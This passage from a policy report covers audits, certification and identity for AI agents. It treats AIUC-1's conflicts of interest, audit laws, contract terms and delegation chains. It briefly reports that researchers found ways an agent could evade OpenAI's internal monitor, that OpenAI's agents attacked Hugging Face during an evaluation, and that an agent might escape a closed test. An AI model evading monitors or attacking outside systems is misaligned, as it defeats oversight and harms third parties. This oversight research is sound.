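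The three-month interval also means that if the vendor switches to a new model the day after a test, customers could use it for almost a quarter before AIUC tests it. AIUC-1 does require the vendor to name someone who approves such changes and to test the system internally before making them. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after any significant change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval limits. The manufacturer could write the same condition into its contract.

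### Who defines the agent and picks the auditor

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser accepts that an AIUC-1 report is useful evidence but raises three objections to the scheme, two of which concern the vendor's choices.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which software to submit, and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an assistant that answers questions about invoices and advertise the certificate beside a product that pays them. AIUC has since proposed definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it, but these are for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. Adding a definition to AIUC-1 would help only a little, because the vendor would still choose which of its agents to submit. A precise statement of scope on each certificate would help more.

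AIUC largely agrees about the limits of scope, even though it sells certificates. In its submission, it distinguishes certification, which shows that something met specified criteria, from an assessment of one configured system where it will work. It also warns that a provider's certificates do not show that a customer has set up the product safely.

Zeltser's second objection is that the vendor picks and pays its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser argues that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Vendors also choose and pay their auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, so the whole trade has this weakness. An auditor hired by the vendor can score at most 2 out of 3 for control on the independence grades described earlier.

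AIUC-1 has a protection against lenient auditors that SOC 2 lacks, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. An auditor might overlook a missing policy, but it can't make those tests easier. AIUC also observes a new audit firm at work before fully accrediting it. Sensiba first had provisional status, and AIUC then watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform. Sensiba names five other firms in the scheme, including BDO and Grant Thornton. More auditors will make certificates easier to get, but will also give vendors more chances to shop for a lenient auditor.

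Most of the scheme then depends on AIUC's own judgement, which is a drawback. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits of operational controls for AIUC-1. Three national accreditation bodies oversee BSI's work on ISO/IEC 42001, whereas auditors working on AIUC-1 answer to AIUC.

Many participants also have more than one role. UiPath helped to write AIUC-1 and holds a certificate under it. Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its agents, which help accountants with audits, and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. Few of the people praising the scheme are therefore disinterested. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because standards bodies often depend on companies in the industry for expertise.

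### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

The third objection is the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

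AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If they certify a dangerous agent and it causes an insured loss, AIUC loses money. This answers the analogy to rating agencies, which had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated.

The strength of that answer depends on how much AIUC would lose. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and sells the cover, while a partner company (Beazley is one named partner) pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are.

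Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC would earn $50,000 a year from certifying and testing an agent and $15,000 in commission on its insurance, and that a large claim would cost AIUC $200,000 in lost bonuses. Certifying a doubtful agent would be profitable on average as long as the chance of such a claim was below 32.5% (65,000/200,000). A company that received the same $50,000 fee and a full premium of $100,000, but paid a $2 million claim itself, would lose money on average if the chance was above 7.5%. Commission therefore gives AIUC some reason to be careful, but possibly much less than bearing the loss would. The calculation leaves out damage to AIUC's reputation, which could cost it far more than the bonuses.

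The incentive also works only for losses that reach the insurer. A vendor may hold a certificate without buying the insurance. Even with insurance, if the vendor's agent sends the manufacturer's 4,900 euros to a stranger, the manufacturer may absorb the loss, or the amount may be below the policy's minimum claim. AIUC's commission would then be unaffected. AIUC could also charge a higher premium for a risky agent instead of refusing the certificate, but that would protect the insurer and not the agent's users.

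Claims data could settle much of this argument. To show whether certified agents are safer, the insurer would need to publish how many certified and uncertified agents it covers, the value of the transactions they handle, and every claim, including those it refused. The date and result of the last test before each loss would show whether the tests predict losses. The certified and uncertified agents would also have to be similar in other respects, since careful vendors are probably more likely to seek a certificate.

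Testing whether certified agents cause fewer claims than uncertified ones would take a lot of agents. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones caused a claim each year. An analyst would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A scheme that began in 2025 may not have enough customers for some time.

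Certified agents could be safer even if insurance had no influence on the certifier, so testing the founders' argument requires a further comparison. If insured losses do make AIUC more careful, it should be stricter with vendors that buy its insurance than with those that only want a certificate. AIUC could publish how many applicants in each group it rejected or sent back for repairs, and could do so long before there were enough claims to analyse.

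### Reading a certificate for the procurement agent

Suppose the vendor's certificate is dated 1 September 2026. In December, the manufacturer obtains the audit report behind the certificate and compares the report with its own plans.

| | In the report | In the manufacturer's plan | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reads invoices and prepares payments for a person to send | Sends payments itself | Nobody tested the agent with the payment tool |
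| Model | The version in use in August | A version the vendor adopted in November | The next quarterly test will be the first to include it |
| Transaction cap | 1,000 euros | 5,000 euros | The cap may work, but allows larger losses |
| Human approval | Optional control not selected | Required above 5,000 euros | The manufacturer has to provide its own approval step |
| Logs | Core logs only | Monthly audit of the approval rule | The log may not name approvers, and later edits may not show |
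| Stopping | Optional requirement not selected | A clerk can halt the agent | Nobody checked that this works |

The vendor may have left all these gaps without breaking a rule. The core AIUC-1 controls require activity logs with suitable storage and access limits. Recording the full chain of an agent's actions, including approvals, and making the log tamper-evident are optional. An agent could therefore have a valid certificate even if an auditor can't tell from its logs whether a person approved a 6,200-euro payment.

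The stray payment of 4,900 euros could also get past every core control. The agent would use an approved payment tool, stay below the cap and log the call. A check of the call's details would stop the payment only if it compared the account number with the manufacturer's list of confirmed accounts. The vendor's auditor had no reason to look for a rule specific to one customer.

The manufacturer could ask the vendor to include payments to unconfirmed accounts when it defines its agent's high-risk outputs, so that AIUC tests for them every quarter. If the vendor refuses, the manufacturer can run the tests itself. It should run some of them even if the vendor agrees, because no outside tester has seen its supplier file or approval rules.

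Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and treating a vague answer such as "the agent" as a warning. Buyers should also request the latest quarterly results and ask whether the vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification too. Zeltser says vendors may be able to satisfy some safety and society controls with documents alone. In the July release, this applies mainly to the society controls, because the two core ones rely on test results from the developer of the underlying model. The safety requirements include three of the six outside tests.

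*BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a claim by BlackLine, whose software does accounting work for finance departments, that it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate. A platform may contain many agents, so a customer would need to know which of them AIUC tested and with what permissions.

### When a certifier should withdraw a certificate

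A certifier that finds a serious fault can withdraw the certificate, or suspend it while the vendor repairs the agent. A certificate can also expire even if no fault was found, because the vendor dropped the product or decided not to pay for another year. A customer deciding whether to keep an agent running needs to know whether its certificate was suspended, withdrawn or left to expire.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must have procedures for suspending and withdrawing certificates. AIUC-1 is less clear. A vendor has to keep passing the quarterly tests, but Mindgard could find no published rule on what follows a failure, such as how long the vendor has to fix the fault. It is also unclear who would tell the customers. If an agent failed in March and the vendor had until June to repair it, the manufacturer might let it keep paying invoices for three months with a known weakness.

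Buyers should ask each scheme's operator whether it has ever publicly withdrawn a certificate, for which product and on what grounds. Vendors and auditors issue press releases when an agent passes, so buyers won't learn about withdrawals from those. They may not learn about them from a public registry either. If a vendor's AIUC-1 mark disappears from its STAR entry, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether AIUC withdrew the certificate, the vendor let it lapse or somebody forgot to renew the listing.

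The number of failures and withdrawals would also help buyers judge how strict a scheme is. Suppose a scheme tests 100 agents four times a year, and each test has a 2% chance of finding a serious fault. Those 400 tests should find about eight faults, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 3,000. If the certifier reported no failures that year, either the agents would be exceptionally good or the tests would be too easy. Having no withdrawals would be less suspicious, since vendors might have repaired every fault in time, but buyers would only know this if the certifier published the failures and repairs.

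Until schemes publish such records, the manufacturer's contract can require the vendor to report a failed test, a suspension or a change of scope within a few days, and let the manufacturer turn off payments until the agent passes again. The manufacturer should also check the certificate's status directly with the certifier, since a copy on the vendor's website will look the same after the certifier withdraws the certificate.

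## Compelling audits through law, contract and regulators

The manufacturer can ask its vendor for logs, test results or an audit, but the vendor can refuse unless a contract or law requires it to provide them. Even a law may achieve little. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when researchers checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

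An audit is enforceable when five conditions are met. Someone must have a duty to undergo it. The auditor must have a right of access to the records and the system, even if the company objects. Someone must check that audits take place, preferably without waiting for a complaint. The penalty for skipping an audit must exceed the cost of having one. Someone must also have the power to halt the agent during a dispute, because it could make hundreds more payments before a court rules. The table applies these five conditions to the main arrangements.

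| Arrangement | Duty | Access | Who checks | Penalty | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US rules on automated trading | Yes | Regulators can demand records | Financial regulators | Fines, loss of licence | Yes |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Yes, but employers judge whether it covers them | No special right | A city agency, mostly after complaints | Up to $1,500 per violation | Only through a court |
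| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Yes | National authorities, once set up | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| White House Accord | A promise | Whatever the company allows | An auditor the company hires | None | None |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | An agreement | Broad, within the agreement | The evaluators | Bad publicity | None |
| California's laws on AI auditors | None to be audited | None | The state checks the auditors | Removal of the auditor from a register | None |
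| A lawsuit after harm | General legal duties | Through the court | The court | Damages or civil penalties | A court order |

### Automated trading and Knight Capital

Financial firms have let software trade shares without human review of each order for decades, so their regulators faced many of these problems first. Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume before they reach the market. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. Exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders in the same way. High-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled ones, for five years. The national regulator can demand those records and a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests.

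The United States relies mainly on the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must run automatic checks that reject orders that exceed set credit limits or are obviously mistaken. The broker must generally control these checks itself, not leave them to the customer whose software is trading. The rule doesn't require a kill function by name. In 2015 the US derivatives regulator proposed requiring one, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020.

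Knight Capital, a large American broker, was already subject to the market access rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth accidentally restarted an old program. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, and within days it needed outside investors to rescue it.

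Knight had some of the right safeguards, but none of them could stop an order. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as warnings. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency, and one attempted repair made the problem worse.

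If the losses had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, a halt after ten minutes would have saved roughly $350 million. But a kill function can't reverse completed trades, while an automatic limit could have prevented most of them. The equivalent for the procurement agent would be a law requiring the payment service to enforce a daily spending limit, whatever the manufacturer's harness allows.

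The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the fine. An operator whose agent harms other people doesn't bear the loss in the same way, so a fine of that size might not change its behaviour.

The trading rules also benefit from the fact that orders reach an exchange through a limited number of licensed firms, each of which can block an order. This would be hard to reproduce for AI agents, because an agent's emails, file edits and payments don't all pass through a comparable set of firms.

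### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor examine an automated hiring tool for bias no more than a year before they use it. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law's definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor. An auditor could therefore use the same AI model as the hiring tool and still count as independent.

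Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for the bias audits and applicant notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

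The city's consumer protection department enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

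Fines can add up quickly because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer can owe up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, so a year of daily use without an audit could cost about $550,000. If the city recognises one violation in 17 among the companies it examines, the expected fine for an examined company is about $32,000, which may be more than an audit costs. But if the city examines only one employer in a hundred, the expected fine falls to about $320. Raising the maximum fine would therefore do much less than examining more employers.

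### The EU AI Act as amended in 2026

The EU AI Act could eventually pass all five tests for some agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition covers agents, although the Act doesn't treat them as a separate category.

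The Act's requirements depend mostly on what an agent is used for. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk. The procurement agent probably wouldn't be, so the Act would not require anybody to log its payments, however large.

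These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law of 8 July, gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had one relevant standard ready by October 2026, on how providers manage quality. The timetable is now:

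| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring agents |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

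National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that enforcement in a country can begin only once its government has set up an authority. A vendor whose agent writes to suppliers must already make sure the people there know they are dealing with AI. If the vendor doesn't, a supplier in a country without an authority may have nobody to complain to.

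From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the maker of a hiring agent to design it to keep logs automatically, and the employer to monitor it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the logs need not be tamper-evident. They also have to be kept for only six months, compared with five years for high-frequency trading. If an applicant challenged a rejection after a year, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the logs.

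Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is a company that uses one. An employer that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system before release. Certain biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Ghanem and Al-Bander equate this assessment with their highest grade for control, which seems too generous. The provider can normally choose its notified body and pays for the work, so by their own definitions the grade should usually be 2.

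A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Osborne Clarke's text defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A provider that lists future model updates as planned changes in the first assessment might therefore be able to replace the model without a new assessment, even though the updated agent could behave quite differently.

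Providers will also have to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, reports about systems under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office, part of the European Commission, go directly to that office. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It could cover a case where a hiring agent unlawfully rejected women, but probably not a stray payment of 4,900 euros, even if the agent were high-risk.

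An authority that finds a dangerous system can order its withdrawal or recall. Withdrawal prevents further supply, but existing customers can keep using the agent. To stop an agent already in use, the authority needs a recall, which includes taking the system out of service or disabling it. Authorities can also demand documents, logs and, in some cases, source code. A large company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

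Many of these powers already exist over the companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these companies. Its power to compel an outside examination of an advanced model is probably the strongest in force anywhere. However, examining the model wouldn't reveal that an operator had given its agent an unlimited payment token.

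### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of oversight in the one-page agreement. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then examines the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

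The Accord defines the auditor's role loosely. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies promised to work with an external "auditor or evaluator", and that the Accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. An evaluator could test a model without giving a signed opinion on whether the company followed a rule. The Accord partly covers agents, because its controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

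The companies met administration officials on 3 December and, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist, and until then they could only compare a company's conduct with the company's own rules.

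Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. A signatory that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. If it falsely advertised an independent audit, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it for deceiving customers.

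The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the standards into law. The Accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time", but Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

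### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders much more access than the Accord specifies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from the evaluation organisation METR would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

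An earlier project shows why such access is useful. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's October report describes several ways an agent could have evaded it. The researchers also found that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. An auditor with only published documents would have had little chance of finding this gap. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

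Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position. A bank examiner's access comes from law, and the bank cannot end it after a critical report. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and it has no power to stop a model's release or fine anyone.

A company's right to redact an audit report is reasonable in principle, since the report could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. But readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a password or an embarrassing finding. Evaluators could help by stating how many passages the company removed, what they were about, and whether including them would change the conclusions.

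### Licensing the auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but it does not require AI companies in general to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' sponsors, argued that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

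Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes AB 1405, which requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the state from 2029. The law covers audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would impair its objectivity, or review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

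The second law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher status as "independent verification organizations" by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. If an audited company is sued, the audit may help it, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption was probably wise, since a developer could have hired a lenient certifier and made it harder for victims to win.

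BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813 before it passed. It argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. The bill also set few minimum qualifications, and did not require applicants to have experience of similar audits, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. BSA would rather California rely on international standards and require companies to assess the risks of their own high-risk systems.

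BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding outside audits, but its criticism of the qualifications is persuasive. An official title could make a weak auditor look competent to customers and courts. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the higher status, according to Mondaq, so it can still fix this. The objection to acting early is weaker, because someone has to train auditors and test methods before a legislature can sensibly make audits compulsory, and official criteria could give auditors a reason to invest in both.

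BSA also worried that companies would feel forced to buy a voluntary audit, because a court might hold the lack of one against them. It asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The pressure on companies will depend on how judges interpret "relevant". If judges give audits a lot of weight, SB 813 could strongly encourage them without requiring them.

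Some narrower duties already exist. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another new California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits. Crowell & Moring mention compulsory safety audits in Illinois. Newsom has also ordered experts to consider placing auditors inside leading AI companies and creating a state-verified "kill switch" for advanced models. Those proposals would address access and the power to halt models, which neither September auditor law provides. Elsewhere, companies are turning to voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while governments delay, according to CEPA, a policy research centre.

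### Suing after the harm

California is also testing existing law. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on this claim.

A lawsuit can address conduct that product rules miss. An agent can attack a real company while it is being tested, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If an unreleased agent escaped from a closed test and attacked a real company, lawyers could argue about whether this counted as testing in real-world conditions. A plaintiff relying on general duties of care would not have to settle that question first.

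The parties to a civil case can also demand internal documents and sworn testimony, so a lawsuit can provide access that an auditor would otherwise have to negotiate. A judge can order a company to stop a practice, but courts usually become involved after the damage, and a case can take years. A court can punish a company for destroying evidence but can't recover a log entry that nobody made, so without a separate duty to keep records, a careless company might be harder to sue than a careful one.

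Lawsuits are also too expensive for small losses. If the vendor's agent sends 4,900 euros to the wrong account, the manufacturer could spend more than that on lawyers before seeing any logs. It would do better to secure access to the logs in its contract.

### Writing the audit into the contract

Where the law is silent, a contract can supply all five elements. For the procurement agent, the manufacturer could ask for terms like these:

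| Element | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Duty | The vendor records the agreed fields for every tool call, including the approver, and keeps them for five years |
| Access | The manufacturer, or an auditor it chooses, receives the logs within five working days; the vendor secures the same right from its own suppliers |
| Checking | The auditor examines a random sample of payments every quarter, and the vendor announces any change of model 30 days ahead |
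| Penalty | The vendor refunds a month's fees for each month of missing logs and repays any payment that broke the agreed rules |
| Power to halt | The manufacturer can cancel the agent's access at any moment, and the vendor must stop the agent within 15 minutes of a request |

The vendor should also have to report serious incidents within a day or two, even when the manufacturer has lost nothing, because a weakness that misdirects another customer's money could affect the manufacturer next. The federal agencies' practices for handling incidents are voluntary, but a contract can make any of them binding on the vendor.

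Some laws already require clauses of this kind. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on another's behalf must allow audits by its customer or the customer's chosen auditor. The EU's stricter Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial companies since January 2025. It requires a bank or payment service that relies on a technology supplier for a critical function to secure rights of access, inspection and audit for itself and its regulator. The payment service could therefore have a right to inspect its AI vendor, while the manufacturer would have to bargain for the same right with the same vendor. Extending such a requirement to other companies' agents would be fairly simple, because it builds on contracts those companies already sign.

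The main obstacle to requiring audits by contract is that many customers lack bargaining power. A large bank may persuade a model provider to accept inspections, but a manufacturer with one agent will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. Several small customers could appoint one auditor and share the report, which would also spare the provider a separate audit for each. If the provider refuses this, the manufacturer can keep its own log at the gateway, limit the agent's payment token, or choose another product.

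A contract also binds only the parties that signed it. The vendor may promise access to everything it holds, but that doesn't include the model provider's records unless the vendor's contract with the provider covers them. An outsider that the agent harms usually has no audit rights. A marketplace has terms that its account holders accepted, and it can close an account or sue, as Amazon did over Perplexity's shopping agent, but a supplier that receives hundreds of unwanted emails has no such terms to invoke.

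## Tying an agent to an identity and an accountable person

A supplier who wants to complain about those emails must first find out whose agent sent them. An auditor can use a log entry as evidence about an agent only if something reliable links the two. A marketplace that bans an agent has to recognise it when it comes back. A person or company must also be accountable for the agent, since the agent itself can't pay compensation or appear in court.

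### What exactly to ban

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses its marketplace account to send the same question to 300 suppliers every morning, although the marketplace forbids bulk messages. The marketplace could ban the model, the running copy of the agent, the account or the operator.

| Banned | Who else loses access | How the messages could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every other customer whose agent uses the same model | The vendor switches to another model |
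| Running copy | Nobody | The harness starts a new copy the next morning |
| Account | Staff who place orders through the same account | The manufacturer opens a second account |
| Operator | All the manufacturer's other agents, and perhaps its staff | The agent returns in the name of a subsidiary |

A ban on the model is the hardest to justify, because thousands of well-behaved agents may share it and the marketplace often can't tell which model an agent uses. A ban on the running copy covers too little. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that one configuration of an agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, each short-lived.

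Accounts cause trouble when several people share an agent. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes an example from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites. A personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients, one of whom uses it to guess passwords at a bank. The bank notices the guessing but sees only Ezra, so it can't stop it without shutting out all four clients.

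The marketplace therefore needs at least two identifiers, one for the account and one for its operator. Suspending the account stops further messages from it, but the marketplace has to know who the operator is to recognise a second account or send a bill.

### Identifiers for running copies

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier with one part for the AI system and another for the running copy, which the paper defines roughly as one chat session. The identifier would link to further information, such as past incidents and the identifiers of any copies that started this one or were started by it. The company that runs the agent for its users would issue and sign the identifier.

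A signature proves who issued an identifier, but someone could still attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. The proposal therefore also ties the identifier to each of the agent's messages. A supplier could then check that the identifier and the message came from the same agent, but not that the linked information is accurate or up to date.

The links between copies are useful when an agent divides its work. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to carry out phone scams, and the agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make the calls. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's identifier with its calls. The police can then follow the links from a victim's call to the original agent and, probably with a warrant, to the user. They might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may mainly save time.

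Few agents seem close to carrying such an identifier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 21 of its 30 agents had no documented practice of even disclosing by default that they were AI. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would let agents without identifiers keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. They also suggest a free automated service, like the one that gives websites their security certificates, for people who run an agent on their own machines and so have no company to issue an identifier.

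### Signed permission from a person

An identifier doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove this with the protocols that already let people sign in to one service with an account at another. For the procurement agent, it would work like this:

1. The purchasing manager signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the manager.
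2. The manager or the vendor registers the agent with the same provider. A second token describes the agent and, if useful, its known limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, the permitted actions, and an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the manager has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace, which checks the signatures and limits before accepting an order.

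The marketplace can then verify that the manager gave the agent these permissions, but not that the agent is doing what the manager wanted, because a hijacked agent would present the same tokens. Exact limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. South and colleagues recommend having an AI model turn plain-language instructions into precise rules for the user to review. For example, "Pay our usual suppliers" might become a list of accounts and a maximum of 5,000 euros.

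Many companies already use the underlying protocols, but not in this way. In a 2026 survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let them use employees' credentials. If the procurement agent signs in as the manager, the marketplace's records will show that the manager placed every order.

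### Where responsibility gets lost

The manager authorises the procurement agent to spend up to 5,000 euros. The agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery of order 7731 for at most 600 euros, including customs fees. The freight agent passes the customs work to a broker's agent, with a limit of 150 euros. The broker's agent misreads the order and pays a 900-euro fee.

| Step | Permission that should pass on | Who appears in the credential |
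|---|---|---|
| Manager to procurement agent | Up to 5,000 euros for purchases | The manager and the agent |
| Procurement agent to freight agent | Up to 600 euros for delivery of order 7731 | The freight company |
| Freight agent to broker's agent | Up to 150 euros for customs fees on that order | The broker |

The customs office receives a valid credential from the broker and accepts the money. The request includes neither the 150-euro limit nor the manager's name. The trail broke at the second step, when the freight agent began using its own company's credential. If the procurement agent had lent out its token instead, the manufacturer would appear to have made the payment itself.

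An investigator can still work backwards through the three companies' logs if all three kept them. Each company then has an excuse. The manager never chose the broker, the freight company passed the limit on, and the broker may reply that the limit arrived as a sentence in a message rather than as an enforceable rule.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent three or four steps down such a chain. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) likewise finds that existing methods suit a single organisation and a few steps. To fix this, each party could sign the permission it passes on. The customs office could then check every signature, confirm that no limit had increased along the way, and reject the 900 euros.

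That would require the companies to describe permissions in the same terms, which they currently don't. Limits on each step also don't control the total. If the procurement agent gave ten sub-agents 600 euros each, together they could spend 6,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against a shared total before the action goes ahead. Even a complete chain would only show who permitted what, and the companies' contracts or a court would still have to settle who bears the loss.

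### Signed web requests

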